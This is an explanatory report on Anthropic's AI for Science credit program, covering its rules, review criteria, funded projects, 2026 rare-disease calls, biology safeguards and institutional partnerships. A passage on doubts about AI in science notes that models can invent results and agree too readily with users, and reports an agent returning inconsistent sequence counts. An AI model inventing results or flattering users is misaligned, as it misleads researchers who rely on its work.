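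Legal residents of Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Sudan, Syria, Crimea and the self-declared Donetsk and Luhansk republics can't apply. VOI wrote that the 2025 rules excluded "citizens" of such countries, which may have been loose wording. An Iranian biologist living in Boston, for example, would be excluded by a citizenship rule but eligible under the residence rule, unless US sanctions or export controls barred her in some other way. Anthropic's employees, their close relatives and members of their households can't apply either.

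Getting a university's consent can be slow. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) is a study of the public terms of ten programs that give researchers access to AI, including AI for Science, and of Lavinda's own request for permission to use a free AI workspace at a US university. After 18 days, the university had sent only an automatic ticket. A single case is weak evidence about universities in general, but the same delay after an AI for Science award would use up a tenth of the six months.

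As in the External Researcher Access Program, Anthropic reviewed applications on the first Monday of each month. The program launched on a first Monday, so the first regular review was presumably on June 2. Applicants who needed credits sooner could buy them.

Anthropic's team, including experts in the relevant subjects, reviewed the applications. In the rules, Anthropic promises an "objective evaluation" in which the highest-scoring applications win, but it also keeps sole discretion over the choice and makes every decision final. It published no scoring scale, so applicants cannot check whether the evaluation was objective.

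If the geneticist wins, Anthropic emails her, and if she doesn't answer within five business days, it may offer the credits to someone else. She may also have to sign a statement that she has followed the rules, and a publicity and liability release, within 14 days. If she loses, she hears nothing. Anthropic says it receives too many applications to answer each one. This is understandable for small awards, but a standard rejection email would take little effort, and without one she can't tell whether the problem was her credentials, her idea or a biosecurity concern.

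### The four criteria

Anthropic judged applications on scientific merit, potential impact, technical feasibility and biosecurity. It defined scientific merit mostly by the team's credentials in its own subject and in AI, and by its affiliation with a research institution. An unknown researcher would therefore start at a disadvantage, even with an excellent question. For potential impact, Anthropic wanted a contribution to critical foundational research or a clear path to using the result on a larger scale.

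Anthropic defines technical feasibility as the "value of our model as applied to your use case", whereas the term normally means whether a project can work. A workable project could therefore do badly on this criterion if it needed ordinary statistics or a specialised protein model more than it needed Claude. The definition is sensible in that credits that buy only Claude would be wasted on such a project. The launch announcement gave a broader criterion, which was whether AI could meaningfully speed up the work. Picking projects for their fit with Claude will also tend to produce success stories that are a poor guide to how much Claude would help an average laboratory.

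Biosecurity screening checks that the proposed research could not enable harmful applications. Anthropic had a particular reason to include it, because biology was both the field it most wanted to support and one where it feared catastrophic misuse. Less than three weeks after launching the program, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

It is easy to decide that a search for new malaria drugs should pass and a plan to make a virus spread faster should not. A project to predict which mutations would let a virus escape existing antibodies is harder to judge, because the results could help researchers design a better vaccine or help someone else design a more dangerous virus. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published who screens the applications, how they decide such cases or how many they have rejected.

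Researchers whose proposals passed the screening still had to follow the Usage Policy in their work, so Claude could refuse an approved virologist's questions. Anthropic partly addressed this in its July 2026 call for rare disease projects, which offers possible exemptions from its biology classifiers.

### What recipients owed Anthropic

The official rules don't require recipients to publish, share data, release code or thank Anthropic in their papers, and they give Anthropic no right to review drafts or block results. A team that found Claude useless could say so in print. But a team could also drop a failed project without telling anyone, which would make the public record look better than the program's real results.

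Anthropic may use recipients' names, biographies, photographs and voices in advertising worldwide, forever and without payment, except where the law forbids it. Recipients must also take part in surveys and interviews that Anthropic conducts with its own tools. Anthropic may keep and study the transcripts and publish anonymised, aggregated findings. It says elsewhere that working with scientists lets it incorporate feedback from real research, so the interviews are probably partly product research. The ordinary terms of service for the recipient's account govern what Anthropic may do with prompts and Claude's answers.

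Some of these duties may be newer than the program. VOI's summary of the 2025 rules includes the five-day deadline, the tax warning and Anthropic's right to cancel the program, but it doesn't mention publicity or interviews.

Applicants also give up any claim against Anthropic if it has developed something similar to their proposal. Funders and competitions often ask for this to avoid lawsuits over coincidental similarities. It is a little more uncomfortable here because applicants are sending unpublished ideas to a company that now has its own biology research lab.

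### Projects from the first year

Anthropic hasn't published a full list of recipients. *How Scientists Are Using Claude to Accelerate Research and Discovery* (2026), an unofficial rewording of Anthropic's January 2026 post, presents three university projects alongside the program but doesn't say outright which of them received credits.

Biomni, from Stanford University, is an agent that chooses from hundreds of databases and programs to carry out requests that biologists type in plain language. In one example, it took 20 minutes to analyse a genome-wide association study, which looks for genetic variants that are more common in people with a certain disease or trait. This work typically takes months. Biomni also took 35 minutes to process more than 450 files of wearable-device data from 30 people, a task estimated to take human experts three weeks.

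These comparisons measure only speed. Two other tests of Biomni assess quality more directly. It designed a molecular cloning experiment that matched a postdoctoral researcher's protocol in a blind evaluation. It also recovered known relationships between genes in data from 336,000 embryonic cells and suggested some new ones. The credits may have contributed little to these results, since the team released its first Biomni paper around the end of May 2025, only weeks after the program began.

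The Cheeseman Lab at MIT uses CRISPR, a gene-editing method, to switch off thousands of genes across tens of millions of human cells, then photographs the cells to see the effects. Genes whose loss has similar effects often do related jobs, so software groups genes by these effects. Working out what each group means then takes an expert hundreds of hours. Matteo Di Bernardo, a PhD student, built a Claude-based system called MozzareLLM that suggests what the genes in a group have in common, rates its confidence and picks out the genes worth studying. In testing, Claude correctly identified an RNA modification pathway that other models had labeled as noise. This is encouraging, but it is one example, chosen by Anthropic, which has an interest in showing Claude succeed.

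The Lundberg Lab at Stanford set up the fairest test of the three. It wanted to find genes that affect primary cilia, small antenna-like structures on cells. Human experts listed candidate genes in their usual way, with spreadsheets and published papers, and Claude made another list from a map of how the cell's molecules relate to each other. The lab could then count how many genes on each list affected cilia. It had no result to report in January 2026. A focused experiment like this costs at least $20,000, as much as the largest AI for Science award, and API credits can't pay for laboratory work.

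In July 2026, Anthropic named Every Cure as an existing grantee. Every Cure uses Claude to look for new uses for existing drugs among millions of candidates. The Australian National University joined as an institutional partner in April 2026, with a team that analyses genetic data from people with rare diseases, according to ANU (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic said that it had so far mostly supported scientists using Claude for the biological sciences.

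### Published results

The clearest published result comes from a team at the European Bioinformatics Institute and Heidelberg University. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI can work out what a field believes about a claim, such as whether one protein activates another. Its acknowledgements credit AI for Science, but the paper dates from October 2026, so the award may have come after the program's first year.

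The researchers took 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases and used the curators' records to label each one as supported or refuted. Their system, ProClaim, searches for papers and saves the relevant facts in a file outside the model's working text. A separate judge scores whether the evidence is sufficient. If the score is below 0.8, ProClaim reads its file and searches again, for up to four rounds, before giving a verdict. The verdict can also be "uncertain".

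The table gives the percentage of claims on which each system agreed with the experts. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are general-purpose agents that ran on the same Claude model as ProClaim in this comparison. The bottom row weights each subject by its number of claims.

| Subject of the claims | Claims | ProClaim | Claude Code | Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions between proteins | 101 | 80 | 83 | 86 | 63 |
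| Signals between cells | 305 | 78 | 74 | 74 | 53 |
| Control of genes | 125 | 72 | 82 | 79 | 21 |
| Excited states of atomic nuclei | 85 | 52 | 22 | 19 | 5 |
| Planets around other stars | 102 | 66 | 55 | 57 | 7 |
| All claims | 718 | 72 | 68 | 68 | 37 |

ProClaim's overall lead comes largely from physics and astronomy, and both general-purpose agents beat it on two of the three biology sets. ProClaim declined to answer about 12% of the claims and got about 15% wrong, so a database editor would still have to check its work. The last column overstates the value of searching, because for three of the five sets the researchers had removed claims that a model could answer correctly from memory.

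Ai and colleagues also found that, on three of the five sets, a small judge they had trained matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 at deciding when to stop searching. Researchers with free Claude credits therefore published a cheap replacement for some uses of Claude, which is decent evidence that the credits left them free to do so.

The program probably supported a second paper. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) thanks Anthropic and Google Cloud for API credits that the team used to generate and evaluate its datasets, but doesn't name a program. The team trained its models on a computing cluster at the Perimeter Institute, a Canadian physics institute, because credits for Claude can't pay for training other models.

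### The missing totals

Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* claims that AI for Science has backed "hundreds of projects", which seems to be the only public count. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many people applied, what share it accepted or how many credits it gave away. If 300 projects had each received the full $20,000, the credits would have had a face value of $6 million. The actual total could be much higher or lower, since some recipients may have got less than the maximum and later ones could get $50,000.

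It is also unclear how much of their credit recipients used and how many papers resulted. This is common among such programs. Lavinda found that seven of the ten programs studied reported no measure of use or results, though the published totals don't show which seven.

### Doubts about AI in science

When the program began, many researchers doubted that AI could do much to guide science, mainly because it was unreliable. They thought it could narrow down a long list of candidates, but experiments fail for many reasons that a model may not predict. Some earlier announcements had also disappointed. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made about 40 new materials with the help of AI, but chemists who re-examined the data concluded that none of them was new.

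Doubts about AI's usefulness are harder to defend now that Claude has written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which it did in 2026 in 11 days, largely on its own. Reliability is still a problem, especially outside mathematics, where a computer usually can't check the answer. In *Introducing our Science Blog* (2026), Anthropic admits that models can invent results, agree too readily with the user and get stuck on problems that a specialist would find trivial. Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* (2026) reports that 91% of the researchers the company interviewed wanted more AI in their work, but 79% named trust and reliability as the main barrier.

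The virologist Laura Luebbert and her colleagues gave several AI agents 120 requests for virus sequences from a public database, covering 40 pathogens, and compared the results with counts they had checked by hand. Luebbert reports that average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3% depending on the system. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released the same month it launched AI for Science, the same request for Ebola sequences three times. It should have found 266 sequences, but it returned 106, then 15, then 5. When the team used the results to estimate when the 2014 West African outbreak began, one set gave a date of 1922.

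The researchers then gave the agents a conventional program, gget virus, that handles the database search the same way every time. Accuracy rose above 90% for all the agents and reached 99.7% for the best. Luebbert expects future models may manage without such a tool, but thinks it could still be cheaper and easier to check than an agent that works out the search anew each time.

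## The 2026 science calls: Claude Science projects and rare diseases

In summer 2026, Anthropic held two special rounds of AI for Science, with bigger awards than in the program's first year. The first round accompanied the launch of Claude Science, an app for researchers. The second was only for work on rare genetic diseases.

| | Claude Science projects | Rare disease projects |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | June 30, 2026 | July 20, 2026 |
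| Applications closed | July 15 | August 2 |
| Most credits per project | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Length | 3 months | 6 months |
| Most credits per month | $10,000 | about $8,300 |
| Number of projects | up to 50 | not stated |

Both rounds could pay for much heavier use of Claude than a first-year award, which came to about $3,300 a month. But applications were open for only about two weeks, so anyone who needed a university's permission first could easily have missed the deadline.

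### The Claude Science projects

Claude Science brings the software and databases that biologists commonly use into one app. A researcher types a request in ordinary language, and Claude chooses from more than 60 ready-made skills and database connections, writes the code, and runs it on the lab's own computers or on rented ones. A second AI agent looks for wrong citations and for numbers that don't match the code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), every figure comes with the code and message history behind it. That would help with the inconsistent database searches that Luebbert found, because a colleague could see which search led to which answer, though the search itself could still be wrong.

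Anthropic offered to support up to 50 projects that used the app, with up to $30,000 in credits for each, so the round could total at most $1.5 million at face value. The actual total may be well below that, since Anthropic didn't promise 50 awards or the full amount for each. Modal, which rents out computing power, offered selected projects up to $2,000 worth. Anthropic's credits don't cover this computing, which a project might need to predict a protein's shape or process a large genetic dataset.

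Anthropic invited projects from across the sciences, with an early focus on biology and biomedicine. It planned to notify the winners by July 31, and the projects were to run from September 1 to December 1. It doesn't appear to have published a list of winners.

A team at Johns Hopkins University may be among the winners of the July round. On November 2, India Education Diary's *Johns Hopkins Researchers’ Cancer Cell Mapping Technology Chosen* (2026) reported an AI for Science award for work involving the astrophysicist Alexander Szalay and the university's dermatology department and cancer center. But the July winners should have heard three months earlier, and Anthropic had announced a group of new institutional partners only five days before the report, so the award could just as well be part of that expansion.

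It is too early to expect papers from projects that ended on December 1. For now, the evidence about the app comes from people who tried it before launch, and Anthropic chose which of them to present. The most convincing account comes from Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who studies how thousands of small inherited variants affect the risk of glioma, a type of brain tumor. He said the app cut the time for some analyses to about a tenth, and his group independently validated the results.

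Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, used the app to build a team of agents that read thousands of papers and write long review articles. One review used to take his team as long as two years. He now has about ten, many of them over 100 pages. However, AI agents checked the citations, and his team is still improving those agents with experts' help, so the reviews are probably best treated as drafts. A third user, the biotech company Manifold Bio, used the app to choose the drug targets for its latest experiments, but Anthropic gave no measure of how good the choices were.

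### The case for a themed round

Anthropic said it chose to focus a call on rare diseases because projects were "more generative" when several grantees worked on related questions and exchanged tips. It gave no figures, but the idea is plausible. Two teams studying different diseases may both need Claude to extract symptoms from old case reports, and the second team can start with the first team's instructions and list of typical mistakes. Reviewers can also compare two rare disease proposals more easily than they can compare one of them with a proposal for a quantum simulation. The argument is weaker for companies, which may not want to tell a competitor what they have learned.

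Rare diseases are a sensible theme. By the estimate Anthropic used, about 400 million people have one of more than 7,000 rare diseases. That is an average of fewer than 60,000 people per disease worldwide, and many diseases affect far fewer, so doctors struggle to find enough patients for a trial. Researchers often study each disease in isolation, so they can miss a cause that two diseases share. Some sources put the number of rare diseases as high as 10,000. Counts vary because medical catalogues use different definitions of a disease. Some exclude chromosomal disorders, for example, and others exclude diseases with environmental causes.

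Anthropic divided the call into a track for basic science and a track for drug development. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026) reported that each would get half of the program, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a split. The announcement also doesn't give the number of awards, so the program's maximum total value can't be calculated, unlike that of the Claude Science projects.

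### Track one: finding shared mechanisms

The first track was for clinical researchers, patient organisations and data scientists who wanted to work out disease mechanisms, the chains of events by which a genetic fault makes someone ill. Anthropic's main partner on this track was the Monarch Initiative, an international consortium that organises rare disease data. Monarch's Mondo Disease Ontology matches the names and codes that different catalogues use for the same disease. Monarch's Knowledge Graph links genes to physical traits across species, so a researcher can look up whether a gene that doctors know little about causes, say, muscle weakness in mice.

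Monarch contributors have recently been building DisMech, a library that classifies diseases by mechanism and is easy for AI agents to read. Claude goes through case reports, databases of genetic variants and other public data, and identifies diseases that seem to have similar mechanisms. Monarch invited the grantees to use DisMech and add to it.

One of the projects that Anthropic suggested was to propose and rank links between diseases that share a gene or a biological pathway. It described this in a single sentence, but a team might go about it as follows:

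1. The team picks a group of diseases and uses Mondo to make sure that each has one name and one code.
2. Claude reads the case reports and genetic data for each disease and writes out the mechanism, from the faulty gene to the symptoms, with a source for every step.
3. Claude compares the mechanisms and proposes pairs of diseases that have a step in common.
4. It ranks the pairs by the strength of the evidence.
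5. An expert reads the sources and accepts, corrects or rejects each link in DisMech.

The expert is needed because a shared gene can be misleading. Some mutations in the RET gene make its protein overactive and cause a hereditary cancer syndrome. Others disable the protein and cause Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder. A drug that blocks the protein might help people with the cancer syndrome, but it wouldn't help those whose protein already doesn't work. A system that matched diseases by gene alone would suggest the same treatment for both.

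Anthropic also suggested building tests of how well AI models handle rare disease work, "including an honest accounting of where they fail." Results from the first track are to go on Monarch's website for anyone to use. This improves on the ordinary program, whose rules don't require recipients to publish anything.

### Track two: getting treatments to patients sooner

The second track was for biotechnologists and early-stage biotech companies, whereas AI for Science had been aimed at academic and nonprofit institutions. The track offered access to Claude Science as well as credits, and Anthropic did not announce a publication requirement like the one in the first track.

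Anthropic wrote that getting from a confirmed genetic diagnosis to an available treatment takes one to two years. It must have meant custom-made genetic medicines, because developing a conventional drug takes about twelve years, according to Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, in The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*. Developers of custom medicines spend much of that time waiting for a slot at a certified factory, running safety studies one after another, and assembling thousands of pages of documents by hand.

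Claude can help mainly with the documents. Suppose a treatment takes 18 months to reach patients, and paperwork holds it up for four of them. If Claude cuts that delay to one month, patients get the treatment three months sooner, which is a sixth of the total time. That would mean a lot to the parents of a child who is getting worse. The phrase "radically compress" in Anthropic's announcement might suggest a much larger gain, though Anthropic applied it only to some phases of the process.

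A more technical suggestion was to justify the first dose of a new medicine given to a person. Companies normally test several doses on groups of people, but that is impossible when only one or two patients exist, so the team has to work out a safe dose from other evidence.

It might begin by giving Claude the animal studies. Say that 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight was the highest dose that did monkeys no harm. Large animals usually tolerate less of a drug per kilogram than small ones, so pharmacologists adjust for weight, a method called allometric scaling. A common formula is:

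human dose per kg = animal dose per kg × (animal weight ÷ human weight)^0.33

For a 3 kg monkey and a 60 kg adult, this gives 10 × (3 ÷ 60)^0.33, or about 3.7 milligrams per kilogram. Researchers typically divide the result by a safety factor of 10, which would make the starting dose 0.37 milligrams per kilogram, or about 22 milligrams for this patient.

Claude would next help model how much of the drug reaches the affected tissue over time, and how strong an effect that amount should have. If 22 milligrams were far too little to have an effect, the patient would be taking a risk for no benefit. Claude would also search for the starting doses of similar medicines, because the formula doesn't suit every medicine. For example, body weight is a poor guide to the dose of a medicine that doctors inject into the spinal fluid. Finally, Claude would draft the argument for the chosen dose, including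 any disagreement between the three estimates, and a pharmacologist would check it.

The arithmetic takes seconds with or without Claude. Claude could save the team weeks of finding and reading precedents, but it could also do the most damage there, because a precedent it invented might lead to an overdose.

A US developer needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug in people, and for custom medicines this can mean a separate application for each patient. Anthropic also hoped, more ambitiously, that Claude would find mechanisms that several genetic therapies share, so that developers could test them together in one "basket trial". That depends on the FDA accepting that the therapies are similar, which is harder to speed up than a literature search.

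### What the named partners use Claude for

Anthropic cited three more organisations as examples for applicants. It identified only Every Cure as an existing AI for Science grantee, so the other two may have received credits through the program or just be partners.

Every Cure has many candidates to search because any existing drug might in principle treat any disease. With 3,000 drugs and 7,000 rare diseases, there would be 21 million pairs. No team of doctors could read up on them all, so even a rough ranking would be useful.

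The Centre for Population Genomics, a joint project of Australia's Garvan Institute and Murdoch Children's Research Institute, is building a Claude-based system for classifying genetic variants. Sequencing a sick child's DNA reveals many differences from the standard human sequence, nearly all of them harmless. A specialist has to go through the evidence on the suspicious ones and decide whether each is harmful, harmless or uncertain, which is one of the biggest bottlenecks in diagnosing rare genetic conditions. The system drafts the classification, and an expert reviews it.

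The Violet Research Institute is a small nonprofit that studies ultra-rare genetic diseases, which affect fewer than 1 in 50,000 births. It uses Claude as a general assistant to work through FDA guidelines, process genetic data, analyse experiments and draft regulatory filings. A small organisation like this may benefit more than a large one, because it can't employ a specialist for each of these jobs.

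For all these partners, including Monarch, Anthropic published descriptions but no measured results. It praised the "unmatched pace and scale" of Claude's work on DisMech but gave no figures for either. The variant system would be the easiest to measure. Experts could classify a few hundred variants without seeing Claude's drafts, and the Centre could then measure how often the drafts matched the experts' classifications and how much time the drafts saved. It would also need to check whether experts who see a draft tend to approve its mistakes.

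Anthropic doesn't appear to have named the winners of the rare disease call either. If their awards began in August or September 2026, they will run until February or March 2027. The company warned that Claude can't help where the data is too scarce or disorganised, which is a serious limit for diseases with only a few known patients.

### Which models biologists may use

Winners of the rare disease call could spend their credits on Claude Opus or other generally available models that Anthropic had approved for biology. This excluded professional use of Claude Fable, a more capable line of models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because its tests showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

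Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier detects that a request involves protected biology, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead of Fable. The classifier has a safety margin, so it also catches some requests that are very likely harmless. As a result, Fable is of little use to biology grantees for the main work of their projects.

Anthropic gave captopril as one example of dual-use research. Scientists developed this blood pressure drug by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and a poisoner could ask Claude for help with the same process.

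On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. The change mainly helped students, healthcare workers and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. On August 27, Anthropic confirmed that researchers in biology and chemistry would remain limited to Opus-class models for now.

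How much this hurt grantees depends on their projects. Opus is probably good enough for drafting a regulatory filing or reading case reports, but a team designing a new protein could have been hurt more.

In the call, Anthropic also said that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions." Opus models have their own safeguards, so an exemption could help even a team that never used Fable. But Anthropic didn't explain who would qualify or how long a decision would take, and it doesn't seem to have reported how many exemptions it granted. Grantees arguably have a stronger case for an exemption than most users, because Anthropic has already checked their projects for biosecurity risks.

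Anthropic was setting up a program with the US government to give life science professionals access to its stronger, Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants by August 27. It has since introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which seems to be the result. This program gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards for biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the latest Mythos model, from November 2026, is available to vetted organisations in this way.

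The limit is therefore looser now than when the grantees applied, but they have to pass a second check to benefit. A small patient organisation could find the vetting harder than a drug company with a compliance department would. It is also unclear whether the grantees' credits would cover Mythos, because the call promised only generally available models and Mythos isn't one.

### Anthropic's own drug programs

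At the Claude Science launch event on June 30, Anthropic also announced that it would start discovering drugs itself, focusing first on rare and neglected diseases. Neglected diseases are those that drug companies have traditionally found unattractive, usually because treatments would earn too little. Anthropic planned to concentrate on the early stages of development, before trials in people.

ASCO AI in Oncology reported that Anthropic's executives gave two reasons for the choice of diseases. It would avoid direct competition with the company's pharmaceutical customers, and the work would teach Anthropic what models and tools the industry needs. Those customers were well represented among the speakers at the event. The event page, Anthropic's *The Briefing*, lists the chief executive of Bristol Myers Squibb, the head of research at Genentech, and Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on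 Anthropic's board.

By September, Anthropic had built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed this to Reuters, in a story Deccan Chronicle carried as *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) reported that the in-house programs included rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. The company was also working closely with six outside organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb and the biotech company Generate Biomedicines. These research partnerships are separate from the grants.

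Anthropic's drug programs therefore overlap with the field in which it had just invited biotech companies to apply for credits. Its scientists also had better tools than the grantees, at least for a time. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports results its scientists obtained with both Mythos and Opus models before the company opened its access program for outside scientists.

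## Support for whole institutions: free seats, foundations and US agencies

Anthropic's reviewers decide which projects receive AI for Science credits. During 2026, Anthropic also made agreements with research institutes, universities, foundations and governments. These agreements often involved much larger sums, and the organisations made some of the decisions about who would use Claude and for what.

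### Two American institutes in February

On February 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced partnerships with the Allen Institute, a nonprofit that studies the brain and other areas of biology, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), one of the largest private funders of biology research in the United States. Anthropic called the two institutes its founding partners in the life sciences.

The Allen Institute's part is to develop teams of AI agents with different jobs. One agent might combine several kinds of molecular data from the same cells, while others keep a database of linked facts up to date, model how cells change over time or design the next experiment. The institute also gives the example of an agent that classifies brain cells by function, shape and other properties. It produces some of the largest datasets in biology, and its staff spend a lot of time sorting and labelling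 them.

HHMI's work is based at its Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, which is known for inventing laboratory tools. Anthropic and HHMI plan to build specialised agents that have access to a lab's experimental knowledge and work with its instruments and analysis software.

Jonah Cool, who runs Anthropic's life sciences partnerships, said the company chose these two institutes because other scientists rely on what they produce (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*). Researchers in many fields use the Allen Institute's maps of gene activity in the mouse brain, and Janelia developed GCaMP, a protein that lets scientists watch neurons fire. Faster work at either institute could therefore help many other labs, which is a good reason to start there if the institutes share what they build. Anthropic says both partnerships are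 committed to transparency and to advances that help other scientists, which is a bit vaguer than a promise to release the agents.

Cool also hoped that Claude would help scientists choose between experiments. In his example, a researcher has 100 hypotheses and enough money to test ten. Ranking them is meant to save the lab from paying to test the weaker ones, but the lab can't tell whether Claude ranked them well unless it also tests some that Claude ranked low.

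The February announcement doesn't give a sum for either partnership or say whether the institutes receive free credits, pay for Claude, or both. It does say that the Allen Institute gives Anthropic detailed feedback from daily scientific work, including failures that don't show up in more controlled tests. Both agreements look more like joint product development than grants.

### Australia

Around the end of March 2026, Anthropic extended AI for Science to Australia with AUD$3 million in API credits for four institutions. That is about US$2.1 million at the exchange rate Anthropic used, or as much as 104 of the program's original $20,000 awards.

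| Institution | Planned use of Claude |
|---|---|
| Australian National University (ANU) | Research on rare diseases, and computing courses |
| Garvan Institute of Medical Research | Finding out how genetic variants cause disease in particular types of cell, and diagnosing rare conditions in children |
| Murdoch Children's Research Institute | Finding drug targets for childhood heart disease, using stem cells |
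| Curtin University | Data science support for projects in health, law, business, engineering and the humanities |

ANU seems to be the only one of the four institutions with a published figure, which it describes as a donation of AUD$500,000 (about US$350,000). The donation is probably all or mostly free use of Claude, because the university's account refers to courses using "these credits". If the AUD$500,000 is part of the AUD$3 million, the other three institutions share about AUD$2.5 million.

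Much of ANU's credit goes to teaching. Student project teams were already using Claude when ANU announced the agreement, and the School of Computing planned to use the credits in a large first-year course and a new one on building web prototypes. Alex Potanin, who leads this work, said the donation would give every student access regardless of income. This helps students who couldn't afford the better tools some classmates would otherwise buy, but it is far from the original purpose of AI for Science, which was to speed up discovery.

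ANU's rare disease team, led by Dan Andrews, is closer to that purpose. It is trying to turn specialists' knowledge of genetic diagnosis into software, so that diagnosis doesn't depend on the right specialist being available. Andrews said Claude Code let the team build tools so quickly that they had begun to consider much bigger problems. He didn't say how many patients had been diagnosed, and it was too early to expect a count.

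Under the agreements, Anthropic chose the four institutions and described the main projects, but ANU's staff could decide which courses would use the credits. At the Garvan Institute, Anthropic names two senior researchers, Joseph Powell and Daniel MacArthur, as recipients of AI for Science support, although the institute has adopted Claude across its research and operations. A little-known researcher at one of these institutions might find it easier to ask a colleague for support than to convince a reviewer at Anthropic. Researchers at other Australian universities would still have to apply to Anthropic.

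The credits were also part of a wider agreement with the Australian government. In a memorandum of understanding signed the same day, Anthropic promised to share data on how Australians use Claude and to work with the country's AI Safety Institute. The company was preparing to open an office in Sydney and exploring investments in Australian data centres. That week it also announced credits of up to US$50,000 each for venture-backed Australian startups in fields such as drug discovery and climate modelling.

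### The Gates Foundation

The four-year partnership with the Gates Foundation is much larger, at $200 million. Anthropic says it is committing this sum in partnership with the foundation, so some of the money may be the foundation's.

The largest part is for health in low- and middle-income countries. Scientists will use Claude to screen possible vaccines against diseases such as polio before preclinical work begins, and to look for treatments for HPV (the virus that causes most cervical cancer) and preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. Another project will make the foundation's malaria and tuberculosis forecasts easier to use for people who aren't modelling specialists.

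Anthropic and the foundation will set up the programs with partners, and Anthropic doesn't describe an open competition for this support. A health ministry or an established charity therefore has a much better chance of getting it than a lone scientist. However, Anthropic promises to release some of the datasets and tests as public goods, which people outside the programs could also use.

### Free seats for laboratories

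On August 27, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 seats on a Claude subscription plan for one year. A standard seat is free instead of $20 a month. A premium seat, which allows five times as much use, costs $15 a month instead of $100. Anthropic said it intended to add many more seats in the following months.

The head of a lab applies for the free seats with a brief description of her research, and Anthropic checks that she works at an accredited university or nonprofit research institute. According to Anthropic, most applications take five to seven business days, far less than the wait for a monthly round of API credits. She can then get up to 25 seats and decide who uses them, and larger groups can ask for more. The plan covers the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science, engineering and related fields, so a historian would probably not qualify.

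The offer is in effect an agreement with a lab rather than with its university. The University of Rhode Island, for example, told its researchers about it at the start of the academic year and left them to apply. A doctoral student can't apply alone, so she needs her supervisor to be interested.

The discount on each seat gives the value of the whole offer at list price:

- If all the seats are standard: 10,000 × $20 × 12 months = $2.4 million
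- If all the seats are premium: 10,000 × ($100 − $15) × 12 months = $10.2 million

Even the higher figure is modest for a promotion that reaches 10,000 people, and many of them will use less than their plan allows. Anthropic can also move a group back to standard prices if nobody in it uses Claude for 90 days. If every group took 25 seats, the first 10,000 seats would cover only 400 labs.

After 12 months, the seats renew at whatever price Anthropic then charges for the plan, and it promises to notify the administrators first. If they renewed at regular prices, a lab with 25 standard seats at $20 a month each would go from paying nothing to paying $6,000 a year. With 25 premium seats, its annual bill would rise from $4,500 to $30,000. The first increase is small compared with a researcher's salary, but the second could make a lab reconsider how many people need a seat.

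### Bigger projects and other sciences

In the same announcement, Anthropic offered credits of up to $50,000 per project to labs that needed more than a subscription, and said any researcher could apply. It also invited applications from fields outside biology. This was partly a change of emphasis, since Anthropic had earlier described AI for Science as covering physics, chemistry and other fields. By October, the company also listed climate science and mathematics among the subjects it had supported.

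Anthropic particularly wanted ambitious projects that use a lot of computing. Its examples were Claude's protein designs and progress on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers. In projects like these, an agent may work through thousands of steps, trying an idea, checking it and starting again.

Suppose one attempt takes 1,000 steps, and at each step the program sends Claude 100,000 tokens of earlier work and gets 2,000 back. At the November 2026 prices for Opus 5.5, the input costs $400 and the output $40, so $50,000 covers about 114 attempts. If Claude can reread nearly all the earlier work from storage at a twentieth of the price, an attempt costs about $60 and the same credits cover more than 800, ignoring the charge for storing the text. A mathematician could do a lot with either number of attempts, but she might use up the whole award without proving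 anything. That is normal for ambitious research but hard to explain in a report to a funder.

The wider invitation was more useful to physicists and mathematicians than to biologists, whose access to the strongest models Anthropic still restricted.

### The Genesis Mission

Anthropic's largest commitment to science in the United States is to the Genesis Mission, a federal program that aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025. According to PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*, the order required the Department of Energy to build one AI platform from federal scientific data, national laboratory supercomputers and private cloud computing.

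Anthropic agreed to a multi-year partnership with the US Department of Energy in December 2025. It covered energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity, and could affect work at all 17 of the department's national laboratories.

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic committed $150 million over three years, an average of $50 million a year. That would pay for 2,500 of the original $20,000 awards each year, whereas AI for Science had backed "hundreds" of projects in more than a year.

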